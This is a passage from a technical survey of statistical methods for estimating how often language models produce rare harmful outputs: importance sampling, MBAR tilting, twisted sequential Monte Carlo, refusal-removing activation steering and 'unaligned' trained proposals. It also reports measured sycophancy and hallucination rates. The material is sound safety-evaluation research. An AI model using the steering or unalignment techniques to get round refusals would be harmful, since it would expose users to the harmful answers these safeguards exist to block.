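Their first test resembles a rare-event problem. The target was a posterior distribution centred near 5.4, and the function being averaged was zero below 8, about 2.7 standard deviations above that centre. With a normal q₂ around the posterior and a heavy-tailed q₁ centred at 9.3, the squared error was about a hundredth of the theoretical minimum for SNIS.

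They then adapted both proposals automatically. In theory, the squared error can fall almost as fast as 1/N² instead of 1/N if the family of proposals contains the ideal ones. On normal distributions in 10 and 25 dimensions, the method followed this faster rate and its error fell below the SNIS limit. In 50 dimensions, it needed a large number of samples before it began to adapt. On a banana-shaped target that their proposals could not match exactly, it only came close to the SNIS limit, though its errors were still many orders of magnitude below those of ordinary adaptive SNIS. The banana-shaped target is probably the better guide for language models, because no family of them is likely to contain the exact distribution of another model's harmful answers. Separate proposals should still make a good estimate easier to reach, but the error may not fall at the faster rate.

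### The filtered system again

In the earlier example, the system redraws until a filter passes the output, and the pass rate is 95%. Suppose half of an unsafe model's outputs are harmful answers that pass the filter, and these answers occur in the same proportions as under the target. The natural choices are the unsafe model for q₁ and the original model for q₂. A single draw then has a relative error of ρ₁ = 1 in the numerator and ρ₂ = √(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.23 in the denominator, so the numerator should get about four draws in five.

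| Method | Draws for a 10% error |
| --- | --- |
| SNIS, equal mixture of the two models | 530 |
| SNIS, exactly half of the draws from each model | 360 |
| Two proposals, equal numbers of draws | 211 |
| Two proposals, best split (123 and 28) | 151 |
| Two proposals, best split, 10% of the original model mixed into q₁ | 178 |

The version in the last row is probably the best choice. It makes q₁ a defensive mixture, which caps the normalised weights in the numerator at 10/Z, or about 10.5. The sample can still miss kinds of harm that the unsafe model does not produce.

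At 300 tokens per output, the difference between 530 draws and 178 is about 100,000 tokens, which is negligible for most developers. Separate proposals matter more when the denominator is also hard to estimate. For a power distribution, proportional to p₀(x)^α, a few very probable outputs may account for most of Z, and a single SNIS proposal would have to cover those outputs, the typical ones and the harmful ones. With two proposals, q₂ can be the model run at token-level temperature 1/α. In the earlier example with the outputs ab, ba and bb, the weights are then the products of the per-step constants, 0.52 for ab and 0.26 for the others. They average 0.34, the correct Z, and about 13 draws are enough to estimate it to within 10%.

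Either half can also use a method other than importance sampling. Rainforth and colleagues tried annealed importance sampling, which moves each sample through a series of intermediate distributions. Llorente, Martino and Delgado (2025), in *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration*, use thermodynamic integration. In its basic form this connects two unnormalised densities by a smooth path with a parameter β, and obtains the log of the ratio of their constants by integrating an average along the path:

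log Z(1) − log Z(0) = ∫ E_β[∂ log p̃_β(x)/∂β] dβ, for β from 0 to 1

The usual path from the target to its harmful part, p̃(x)h(x)^β, has no intermediate distributions to integrate along. Since h is 0 or 1, h^β equals h for every positive β, and the whole change happens in one jump at β = 0.

### Pairing the two samples

When the two samples are independent, errors in the numerator and denominator can't usefully cancel. Branchini and Elvira try to recover this cancellation by drawing x and y from a coupling, a joint distribution with marginals q₁ and q₂, under which large weights in the numerator tend to occur with large weights in the denominator. They learn the coupling by maximising C.

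In one test, Branchini and Elvira use crime rates in 47 US states to measure how much a regression's conclusions depend on an assumption about its noise. The measure is an average whose variance is infinite under direct sampling from the posterior. With 32,768 draws in total and 200 repetitions, the mean error was 0.315% for the learned coupling, 0.541% for independent proposals, and 0.963% for SNIS with an equal mixture of the two proposals. They note that the comparison leaves out the computation needed to learn the coupling.

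Coupling the numerator and denominator draws gains little in the filtered system. Each numerator weight is either zero or one fixed value, and so is each denominator weight, which limits how strongly the two can be correlated. The best possible coupling lowers the 211 draws in the table to 190, whereas splitting the budget unevenly lowers them to 151. It is also not obvious how to pair two texts so that their weights are positively correlated. Generating both from the same random numbers may not help much, because the two models would soon produce different words.

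### Four methods from physics and statistics

Physicists and chemists have long estimated ratios of constants, because the free energy difference between two states of a system is proportional to the logarithm of such a ratio. Four of their methods, some developed jointly with statisticians, are useful here.

Umbrella sampling comes from Torrie and Valleau's *Nonphysical sampling distributions in Monte Carlo free-energy estimation* (1977). One multiplies the target by a positive bias function b(x) that is large in the region of interest, samples from p̃b with a Markov chain, and divides the bias out again:

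μ̂ = Σ [h(xᵢ)/b(xᵢ)] / Σ [1/b(xᵢ)]

With one bias function, this is SNIS with an unnormalised proposal. Practitioners often use several bias functions, each covering part of the space, and must then estimate the normalising constants of the biased distributions relative to one another.

*On Monte Carlo methods for estimating ratios of normalizing constants* (Chen and Shao, 1997) describes ratio importance sampling, which estimates Z₁/Z₂ for any two unnormalised densities from a single sample. When the densities are p̃h and p̃, this is SNIS, with the same optimal proposal. The paper also considers a version with two independent samples, which is the estimator at the start of this section.

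Meng and Wong's bridge sampling (1996) instead draws from both distributions and compares them where they overlap. For any suitable function b,

Z₁/Z₂ = E₂[p̃₁(x) b(x)] / E₁[p̃₂(x) b(x)]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over draws from the first and second distribution. Applied directly to a harmful-output rate, it fails in an instructive way. Take the first distribution to be the harmful part of the target and the second to be the target itself. The best choice of b is then proportional to 1/p̃ on the harmful outputs. The numerator becomes the fraction of the target's draws that are harmful, and the denominator becomes 1 whatever the harmful draws are. Bridge sampling has turned into direct sampling, and the harmful examples have contributed nothing. The two distributions overlap too little for a single bridge, so one needs intermediate distributions between them.

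The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) combines samples from a whole series of distributions. Shirts and Chodera introduced it in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (2008). Suppose that there are K unnormalised densities p̃_k with unknown constants Z_k, and N_k draws from each. MBAR pools all the draws and treats them as one sample from the mixture. The constants then have to satisfy K equations, one for each j:

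Z_j = Σ p̃_j(xₙ) / [Σ N_k p̃_k(xₙ)/Z_k]

The outer sum runs over all pooled draws and the inner sum over the K distributions. The constants appear on both sides, so the software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor, and setting one constant to its known value fixes that factor. When K = 2, the method is the best version of bridge sampling.

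A small example shows how this method estimates the rate of a rare event. Outputs have a score of 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 under the original model, and a score of 2 counts as harmful. A second distribution multiplies the probability of each output by 100 for every point of score. Its unnormalised masses are 0.99, 0.99 and 1, so its constant is 2.98, though the analyst doesn't know this. Suppose 1,000 independent draws from the original model include 990 with a score of 0, 10 with a score of 1 and none with a score of 2, while 1,000 from the second distribution include 332, 332 and 336. Solving the equations gives a constant of 2.98 and a harmful-output rate of 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, even though the original model's sample contained no harmful outputs. This works because outputs scoring 0 or 1 appear in both samples, which fixes the relative scale of the two distributions.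 The counts here match their expected values almost exactly; in practice, chance would move the estimate by about 8%.

### Tilting a language model

Dorman and colleagues applied MBAR to complete outputs of a language model. They choose a numerical score φ(x) and define a family of tilted distributions

p_λ(x) = p₀(x) exp(−λφ(x))/Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_p₀[exp(−λφ(x))]

A negative λ favours high scores, a positive λ favours low ones, and λ = 0 gives the original model. Intermediate values of λ provide the series of overlapping distributions that MBAR needs.

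Computing the next-token probabilities of p_λ would require a sum over all continuations, so they sample from it with transition path sampling, a Markov chain method that chemists developed for studying how systems move between states. Each step has three parts:

1. Choose a random position in the current output and delete everything after it.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new output x′ in place of the old one x with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))). Otherwise keep x and count it again.

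The acceptance rule doesn't contain the model's probabilities. To see why, call the part that stays a, the old ending b and the new ending b′. The Metropolis–Hastings rule compares the two outputs' probabilities under p_λ and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each ending:

[p₀(a) p₀(b′ | a) exp(−λφ(x′)) × p₀(b | a)] / [p₀(a) p₀(b | a) exp(−λφ(x)) × p₀(b′ | a)]

Every factor of p₀ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so these factors cancel and only the exponentials remain. If outputs can differ in length, the ratio also includes the old length divided by the new length.

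In a July 2026 conference talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrated the rule with completions of "The sky is", using a readability score and a tilt towards complicated text. A new ending raised the score from −3.86 to 2.26, so the chain accepted it with certainty. The next proposal would have lowered the score to 0.91. Its acceptance probability was 0.87, which corresponds to λ = −0.1. The random number drawn was 0.94, so the chain kept the current text.

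The model's probabilities cancel from the importance weights as well. The pooled sample comes from a mixture of tilted distributions in which the k-th has share α_k = N_k/N, and each component contains the factor p₀(x). Dividing the target by the mixture therefore gives

w(x) = 1 / Σ α_k exp(−λ_kφ(x))/Z(λ_k)

The weight depends on the output only through its score, and MBAR supplies the constants.

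This is an exception to the earlier conclusion that importance sampling needs the target's probability for each output. The proposal is a reweighted version of the target itself, so their ratio is known up to a constant even when neither probability is known. Dorman and colleagues conclude that outsiders could study a closed model through a standard interface. The interface would have to let them supply the first part of an answer and receive a continuation from that exact point, which an ordinary chat window doesn't do. If they used a different model to write the new endings, the unknown probabilities would no longer cancel, and they would need token probabilities again.

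### The TinyStories experiment

The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The main prompt was the first 16 tokens of a story about an animal in a forest. Every completion had 100 tokens, at temperature 1. Dorman and colleagues studied two scores separately. One was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age that a text requires:

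4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

An index value of 1 corresponds to ages five to six and a value of 14 to a university student, so high values are unwanted in a model meant for small children. The index was capped at 15, partly because the chains got stuck at outputs with extreme values.

For each score, they ran chains in both directions through ten increasing strengths of tilt, with 40,000 steps per chain at each strength. With this annealing, each chain starts a new tilt from text that is already fairly typical of it. They generated about eight million completions per score this way, or about 4 × 10⁸ tokens, since an average step rewrites only half of the text. They then added 200,000 direct samples to the pool and compared the result with direct sampling on a similar budget of 4.2 million completions, or about 4.2 × 10⁸ tokens.

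The direct samples also make the pool a defensive mixture. About seven million completions passed the convergence checks, so the untilted model's share of the pool was about 1 in 35. No weight can therefore exceed roughly 35.

Direct sampling produced almost no samples in the tails of either distribution. MBAR estimated the tails down to probability densities several orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. In their talk, Dorman and colleagues reported estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about 10⁶ samples, and described this as a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. That factor is the number of direct draws in which one such event would be expected, 10¹⁴, divided by the number of samples used. It isn't a measured reduction in error, and no direct sample could confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁴.

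The internal checks are therefore important, and the paper describes several:

- They discarded the first tenth of each chain, when it may still reflect its starting text.
- They compared parallel chains with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when the chains agree, and dropped every tilt for which it was 1.1 or more.
- They checked that neighbouring tilted distributions overlapped by at least 0.03, a published rule of thumb for MBAR.
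- They resampled whole chains 100 times to get 96% confidence intervals, which allows for the correlation between steps of one chain.
- They recomputed the results from the first half of the steps at each tilt, to see how much the estimates were still moving.

The last check, which doubled the number of steps, was the least reassuring. The estimates changed little in most of the range, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full size. The tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially, Dorman and colleagues conclude. Because the changes were comparable to the confidence intervals or somewhat smaller, the researchers recommend running longer chains rather than more chains, since extra chains reduce only the variance.

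Agreement between chains can't reveal a region that none of them has reached, which is a bigger concern than precision. The most extreme completions on the readability index were long repetitions of one syllable. The model gave these a surprisingly high probability, and strongly tilted chains often got stuck in them. If another kind of hard-to-read text had also been common at the same score, the chains might have missed it and still passed every check.

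The method also worked on four other prompts with half as many steps, and reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case. On one prompt it did worse in the lower tail, which suggests the tilt strengths need adjusting for each prompt. This would be laborious for a safety evaluation with hundreds of prompts, and Dorman and colleagues suggest automating it.

### Yes-or-no harms

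Neither of these scores measures harm, and the July talk still listed applying the method to a safety measure on a larger model as future work. The main obstacle is that a judge's verdict is usually yes or no, and Dorman and colleagues state that tilting on a yes-or-no score is ineffective. Tilting on h itself with exp(−λ) = 1/μ gives the half-harmful distribution that is optimal for SNIS, but, as with AN-SNIS, nothing guides the chain towards the harmful half.

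They propose tilting on a smoother substitute, such as the number of words that suggest an unsafe text. The judge still decides what counts as harm, and the estimate becomes a weighted average of its verdicts:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

The estimate converges to the right answer even if the substitute is inaccurate, because the weights correct for whatever it favours, but the estimate is precise only if the substitute correlates with harm. Harmful answers in harmless vocabulary would stay as rare under every tilt as they are under the original model, and a sample of ordinary size would miss them. The syllable repetitions suggest that a chain rewarded for alarming words may also repeat them in a text that no judge would call harmful.

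Transition path sampling may also work poorly on safety-trained models. Whether such a model complies or refuses often depends on its first few words. With a random cut in a 100-token answer, only about one proposal in ten changes any of the first ten tokens. Those proposals also discard nearly all the text that gave the current answer its high score, so the chain usually rejects them. A chain that starts in a refusal could therefore take a long time to leave it. This is consistent with the failure on very rare events that Yang and colleagues reported.

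Dorman and colleagues list several remedies. A model that can fill in the middle of a text could change the opening and keep the rest. Parallel tempering runs chains with different tilts side by side and sometimes swaps their texts, which lets a stuck chain escape. A fine-tuned model or a jailbreak prompt could propose the new endings, but this would require token probabilities.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

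Another way to estimate a constant is to steer the text while the model is writing it, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) do in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their target has the form p₀(x)g(x)/Z. If g is the harm indicator h, then Z is the harmful-output rate. For a target with its own unknown constant, one runs the method twice, once for Z_A and once for Z.

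Sequential Monte Carlo writes K outputs in parallel, called particles. After each token it gives every particle a weight, then resamples, so that promising particles multiply and poor ones disappear. The difficulty is to tell which unfinished texts are promising when g applies only to complete ones. A twist function ψ_t supplies a guess: it maps the first t tokens to a positive number. The ideal twist is the average of g over everything the model might write next,

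ψ_t⋆(x₁, …, x_t) = E_p₀[g(x) | x₁, …, x_t]

For g = h, this is the probability that the text will end in harm. If q is the distribution from which the particles draw their next token, the weight at step t is

w_t = p₀(x_t | earlier tokens) ψ_t(x₁, …, x_t) / [q(x_t | earlier tokens) ψ_{t−1}(x₁, …, x_{t−1})]

with g in place of ψ at the last step and ψ₀ = 1. Multiplying the average weights of all the steps gives the estimate of the constant:

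Ẑ = Π_t [(1/K) Σ w_t], where the sum runs over the K particles

This estimate is unbiased for any positive twist. Suppose a model opens with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. A fifth of the compliant answers are harmful and none of the refusals are, so μ = 0.0002. The ideal twist is 0.2 for the compliant opening and 0 for the refusal, but the learned twist is 0.1 and 0.001. Drawing openings in proportion to p₀ψ makes 9.1% of the particles comply, and every particle gets a first weight of 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001099. The original model then finishes the texts. Harmful texts get a second weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and all others get 0, so the second weights average 0.091 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.182. The product of the first weight and this average is 0.001099 × 0.182 = 0.0002, which equals μ. Even this poor twist makes harmful outputs about 90 times as common as under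 direct sampling.

Zhao and colleagues learn the twists by training on samples drawn approximately from the target distribution. When harmful outputs are very rare, an unsafe model could provide the first examples.

Unlike the others in this section, this method can bound its own error from both sides. The average of log Ẑ over many runs is at most log Z, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average (Jensen's inequality). Running the same algorithm with one particle replaced by an exact draw from the target distribution p₀g/Z gives an upper bound, because Ẑ is then too large on average and the mean of log Ẑ is at least log Z. The estimate is good if the two averages are close together, while a large gap means that the twists or the number of particles are inadequate. A poor set of particles that agree with each other would pass a Gelman–Rubin check but would still leave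 a gap between the two averages.

The upper bound requires an exact draw from the target, which here means a harmful output sampled directly from the original model. At μ = 10⁻⁶, each such draw takes about a million direct samples. The lower bound doesn't require one, but if every particle in a run turns out harmless, Ẑ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Markov's inequality gives a bound that holds even when Ẑ can be zero. Since Ẑ is unbiased and never negative, it exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most one run in 20. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the rate isn't tiny, but a low estimate provides little evidence about the rate without the upper bound.

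In later work, Zhao, Li and colleagues turned from measuring such outputs to preventing them (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025). Their training method, RePULSe, learns a proposal that finds low-reward outputs and then lowers the model's probability of producing them. They report a better balance between average reward and the probability of undesirable outputs than with standard reinforcement learning. A developer who trains a model this way can also use the learned proposal as a candidate for q₁ to measure the remaining harm, provided that the weights use the model's probabilities after training.

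## The case for using exact token probabilities

The probability of an output can be computed exactly under an open-weight autoregressive target model, and also under the proposal if that is another autoregressive model. Dividing by the sum of the weights would then introduce a bias and a minimum error without any benefit. For example, if half of the proposal's outputs are harmful and it keeps the target's relative probabilities within the harmful and harmless groups, SNIS needs four times as many samples as the ordinary estimator.

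The bias of SNIS is small for one prompt with a large sample, but evaluations often cover many prompts with a small sample for each. In the four-output example, the leading term of the bias is about 0.0055/N, so with 50 draws the estimate is 5–6% too high on average. Averaging over 10,000 similar prompts would remove nearly all of the random error but none of this bias, which ordinary importance sampling doesn't have.

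Exact weights also save work. Harmless outputs add zero to the ordinary estimate, so the analyst needs the target's probability only for outputs that the judge marks as harmful. The proposal also does not have to cover refusals, as it would for SNIS.

### A steered proposal

Angell and colleagues use the ordinary estimator with exact weights. Their proposal is the target model under activation steering, which changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They find a direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and remove part of the activations' component along it. The steered model refuses less often, and its probabilities are still exact. With a steering strength of zero, it is identical to the target.

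Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also less like the ones that the target would give. Two further settings bring the proposal back towards the target. The first mixes the two models at every token. If u is the steered model and m is the target's share, the next-token probabilities are

q(v | earlier tokens) = (1 − m) u(v | earlier tokens) + m p(v | earlier tokens)

Mixing the target distribution into the proposal at each token ensures that the proposal can produce any output the target can, but it limits the importance weights far less than a defensive mixture of whole outputs does.

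The second setting is a switch. The steered model writes the first k tokens and the target writes the rest. The remaining tokens have the same probability under both distributions, so they cancel from the weight:

w(x) = p(t₁, …, t_k)/u(t₁, …, t_k)

The model in the earlier example opens with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. A fifth of its compliant answers are harmful, so μ = 0.0002. Suppose the steered model writes only the opening, complying half of the time, and the original model finishes the answer. Every compliant answer then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. One draw in ten is harmful, so the average of weight times harm is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, which equals μ. Reaching a 10% relative error takes 900 draws, compared with about 500,000 for direct sampling. Letting the steered model finish the answers might make harm more common, but the weights would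 then vary with every later word.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switch point with the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs using randomly selected settings, weight the harmful ones, and search a grid for the combination that gives those outputs the highest weighted log-probability. Testing a combination takes one pass of the model over the stored outputs, without generating new text. They run this search on 10% of the queries and use the best combination for the whole dataset.

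### Tests of the steered proposal

The main experiment used the 313 StrongREJECT queries and the five safety-trained models from the repeated-sampling study. For each query, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with the harmful fraction of 10,000 direct samples, and most pairs agreed closely. They report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also report estimating rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 weighted samples, whereas 500 direct samples at that rate would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

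The 10- to 20-fold saving in samples is about the ratio of the sample sizes compared (10,000 to 1,000 or 500), so it is a poor guide to how efficient the method could be. At a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁴, a proposal that gave harmful answers half the time, and kept the target's relative probabilities within the harmful and harmless answers, would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of about 10,000. The experiment could hardly have confirmed this, since 10,000 direct samples contain about one harmful answer at that rate. The comparison also leaves out every query for which the direct samples contained no harmful answers.

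The paraphrase experiment provides a more independent check. Angell and colleagues took 100 queries, picked the paraphrase of each with the highest estimated rate, and drew 100 direct samples from both wordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original queries produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the selected paraphrases. The shares rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates had identified more dangerous wordings. This supports the estimates for high rates but provides little evidence about values such as 10⁻⁹.

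Choosing the settings carefully also reduced the error. With 500 samples per query, the selected proposal had a lower squared error than proposals with any other steering strength tried, on every model tested.

The method also works on harmless requests. In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as showing the trait only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

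The estimates for single queries can also help to forecast the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harmful-output rate is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 1,000 has a rate above τ, a batch of 1,000 new queries contains at least one such query with probability 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same question probably ended up in both sets. Forecasting the risk from questions on new subjects would be harder.

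All of these models answer without a hidden chain of thought. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to reasoning models by weighting the chain and the answer together, but they haven't tested this. They also outline a version for conversations, in which another model plays the user. This user model writes its messages in the same way under the target and the proposal, so its probabilities cancel and the weight is the product of the weights of the tested model's replies. This version would estimate the harmful-output rate for simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

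### A proposal trained for the event

Steering adjusts only a few numbers, whereas Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a proposal by changing the target model's parameters. The result is another autoregressive model with exact probabilities, and the final estimate again uses ordinary importance sampling. The method is intended for events so rare that the analyst has no examples.

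The design follows from a formula for the variance. Let α be the share of the proposal's outputs that belong to the event, and let p_A and q_A be the target and the proposal restricted to the event. Then

relative variance = [(1 − α) + χ²(p_A‖q_A)]/(αN)

The first term in the brackets falls as the event becomes more common in the proposal. The second term measures how far the proposal distorts the target's proportions within the event. With α = 0.5, reaching a 10% error takes 100 draws if there is no distortion and 1,900 if the chi-squared divergence is 9.

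Training has to raise α before it has seen the event, so the yes/no event gives it nothing to work with. Yang and colleagues therefore add a surrogate S, a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely. In their main tests, the event is that a particular token v appears anywhere in an output of L tokens, and the surrogate is the average log-probability of v over all positions:

S(x) = (1/L) Σ log q(v | earlier tokens)

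The surrogate doesn't define the event or enter the estimate, so it can be inaccurate in some ways. If it also rewards outputs outside the event, the proposal wastes some samples on them. A surrogate that fails to reward part of the event is more dangerous, because the proposal may then almost never produce outputs from that part, and any that do appear will have very large weights.

To limit distortion, training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the target. At every position in a sampled output, the penalty R adds the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

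R(x) = Σ KL(q(· | earlier tokens), p(· | earlier tokens))

The training objective is the average of S(x) − λR(x) over a batch of outputs from the current proposal. The chi-squared divergence appears in the variance, but it is hard to penalise directly because its largest contributions come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever draws. A batch usually misses these outputs and so underestimates the divergence when it is large.

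The proposal collapses onto a few ways of producing the event if the penalty strength, λ, is too low, and the event stays rare if λ is too high. After each training batch, the software calculates the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of samples, then raises λ if the fraction is below its target and lowers λ if it is above. While fewer than 10% of the outputs show the event, the software calculates this fraction over the whole batch, with a target of 0.005. After that, it uses only the outputs that show the event, with a target of 0.1.

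The main tests used batches of 128 outputs, so the fraction can never be below 1/128, or about 0.008. With these settings, λ can only fall during the first phase, and the feedback can both raise and lower it only once the event has become common. Even then, the feedback can't detect parts of the event that the proposal never produces, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rates down to one in a billion

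Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Some events had probabilities close to 10⁻⁹. They chose token events because next-token probabilities give precise reference values even for events this rare.

Sampling methods can be compared by how many samples they need for 95% of their estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, a trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples on average and direct sampling about 92 million. On Gemma-2, with 10-token outputs, the figures were about 1,400 and 135 million.

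Training each proposal used 300 batches, or 38,400 outputs. For 50-token outputs, training took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU, while drawing 1,100 weighted samples took about half a minute. Even with training included, as a fair comparison requires, the average saving for GPT-2 Small in this range of probabilities was more than 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level shown.

The gain is much smaller for more complex or more common events. The table gives results for events in which three chosen words appear in a set order within ten tokens. A gain below 1 means direct sampling was more efficient.

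| Probability of the event | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Gain including training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Training saves more work than it requires here only when the event is rarer than about 1 in 30,000. When the three words could appear in any order, the gain at an event probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ was only 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover all the orders.

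The test closest to a safety evaluation used a simple profanity classifier, which adds up a score for each token. At the strictest threshold, the event had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ in ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. The trained proposal needed 64 samples, while direct sampling needed about 35,000. But training took 213 seconds, and the direct samples would have taken about 160, based on the measured times. An evaluator with one prompt and a rate near 10⁻⁴ would therefore do better to sample directly. Steering is more attractive in this range because one setting can be reused for hundreds of queries, as Angell and colleagues do.

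Yang and colleagues also compared making the change in the model's weights, activations and output scores. Changing the weights worked best, and its advantage grew as the required accuracy increased. This suggests that the steered proposals may be too inflexible for very rare harms, although the activation version in this test had neither mixing nor switching.

### Known distributions over prompts

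Importance sampling with exact probabilities can also estimate how often a random prompt causes a failure. Each weight is then the ratio of a prompt's probabilities under two distributions, and the analyst can know both probabilities exactly by defining the distributions.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem with small transformers of one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton built eight distributions over prompts, such as random hexadecimal strings or Spanish words in random order. Apart from some fixed text, the tokens in each prompt are drawn independently. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the event of interest is that it outputs a particular target token. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. Each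 estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model calls.

Their first sampler keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. Using gradients, it gives each possible token v at position i a score sᵢ(v) for how much it raises the model's score for the chosen token, and then sets

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/τ)

where τ controls the strength of the change. Normalising qᵢ takes only a sum over the vocabulary, so the weights are exact. The method can't represent combinations, such as a case where the chosen token becomes likely only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same.

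The second sampler handles combinations by tilting whole prompts. If M(x) is the model's score for the chosen token after prompt x, the proposal is

q(x) = p(x) exp(M(x)/τ)/Z

A Markov chain samples from this distribution by changing one token at a time. Now Z is a sum over all prompts, and Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same sample, using the identity Z = 1/E_q[exp(−M(x)/τ)]. Putting this estimate into the ordinary formula gives

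μ̂ = Σ exp(−M(xᵢ)/τ) h(xᵢ) / Σ exp(−M(xᵢ)/τ)

where h(x) = 1 if the model picks the chosen token. They don't use the name, but this is SNIS. Knowing the target exactly is therefore not enough to avoid self-normalising if the best available proposal has an unknown constant. They report that the way of estimating Z made little difference, because most of the error came from other steps.

Both samplers beat direct sampling, which almost always gives an estimate of zero at this budget. They also beat two methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. On the four-layer model, always guessing the best constant gave a typical error of a factor of about 14. The first sampler reduced this to about 7.5 and the second to about 5.3, after a fitted correction that replaces estimates of zero. The first sampler did better on the one-layer model and the second on the four-layer model, probably because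 combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Even an error of a factor of 5.3 is large, and the event being estimated was a single output token.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to larger models and a more realistic kind of failure. They replaced the names and numbers in grade-school maths problems with slots, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The target distribution is uniform over these versions. The model answers each version K times, and a version counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong.

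The proposal chooses each slot's value independently, with probabilities that the cross-entropy method learns over ten rounds. Kim and colleagues then form a defensive mixture in which the uniform distribution makes up 10%, 30% or 50%. The weights depend only on the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the slot values, so computing them doesn't require the language model's probabilities. This let them include Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is available only through an API.

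The method works because failures cluster. On one problem, Gemini repeatedly got the product 35 × 43 wrong, and importance sampling needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. But most savings were between 1 and 10 times, and a few were slightly below 1. One reason is that changing the probabilities of a single slot has a limited effect. If one value of that slot causes 80% of the failures and the other 20% are spread evenly, the change can't save more than a factor of five, because the remaining failures stay as rare as before. Savings can be larger only when failures depend on several slots at once.

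Many measured rates were well above one in 100,000, despite the title. On one problem with K = 16, the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Kim and colleagues could rank these models even though both are more than 99.9% accurate. But the learning rule only changes the proposal after a round with at least one failure. Where a model never failed, they could report only the usual binomial bound, about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ after a million runs.

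### Why user traffic is different

Importance sampling needs the probability that real users would send each prompt the proposal produces, including prompts that nobody has yet sent. No formula gives these probabilities, and a company's logs, even of millions of conversations, provide only samples. Self-normalising can't help, because it cancels only a factor shared by all prompts, and here the unknown factor differs from prompt to prompt.

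One answer is to define the traffic as the output of a generative model. The Alignment Research Center, which carried out Wu and Hilton's study, lists this as a possible input distribution in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. An autoregressive model trained on logged prompts would give exact probabilities. The resulting estimate would be precise for the fitted model but could still be wrong for real users. If the model generates a dangerous type of prompt ten times too rarely, the estimated harm from that type will also be ten times too low. Such errors would be hard to notice because the logs contain few examples of rare prompts.

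A more reliable option is to treat the log itself as the target. Each of its n prompts has a known probability of 1/n. An evaluator can choose prompt cᵢ with a different probability sᵢ, estimate its harmful-output rate μ(cᵢ) with a steered model, and average

μ̂(cᵢ)/(n sᵢ)

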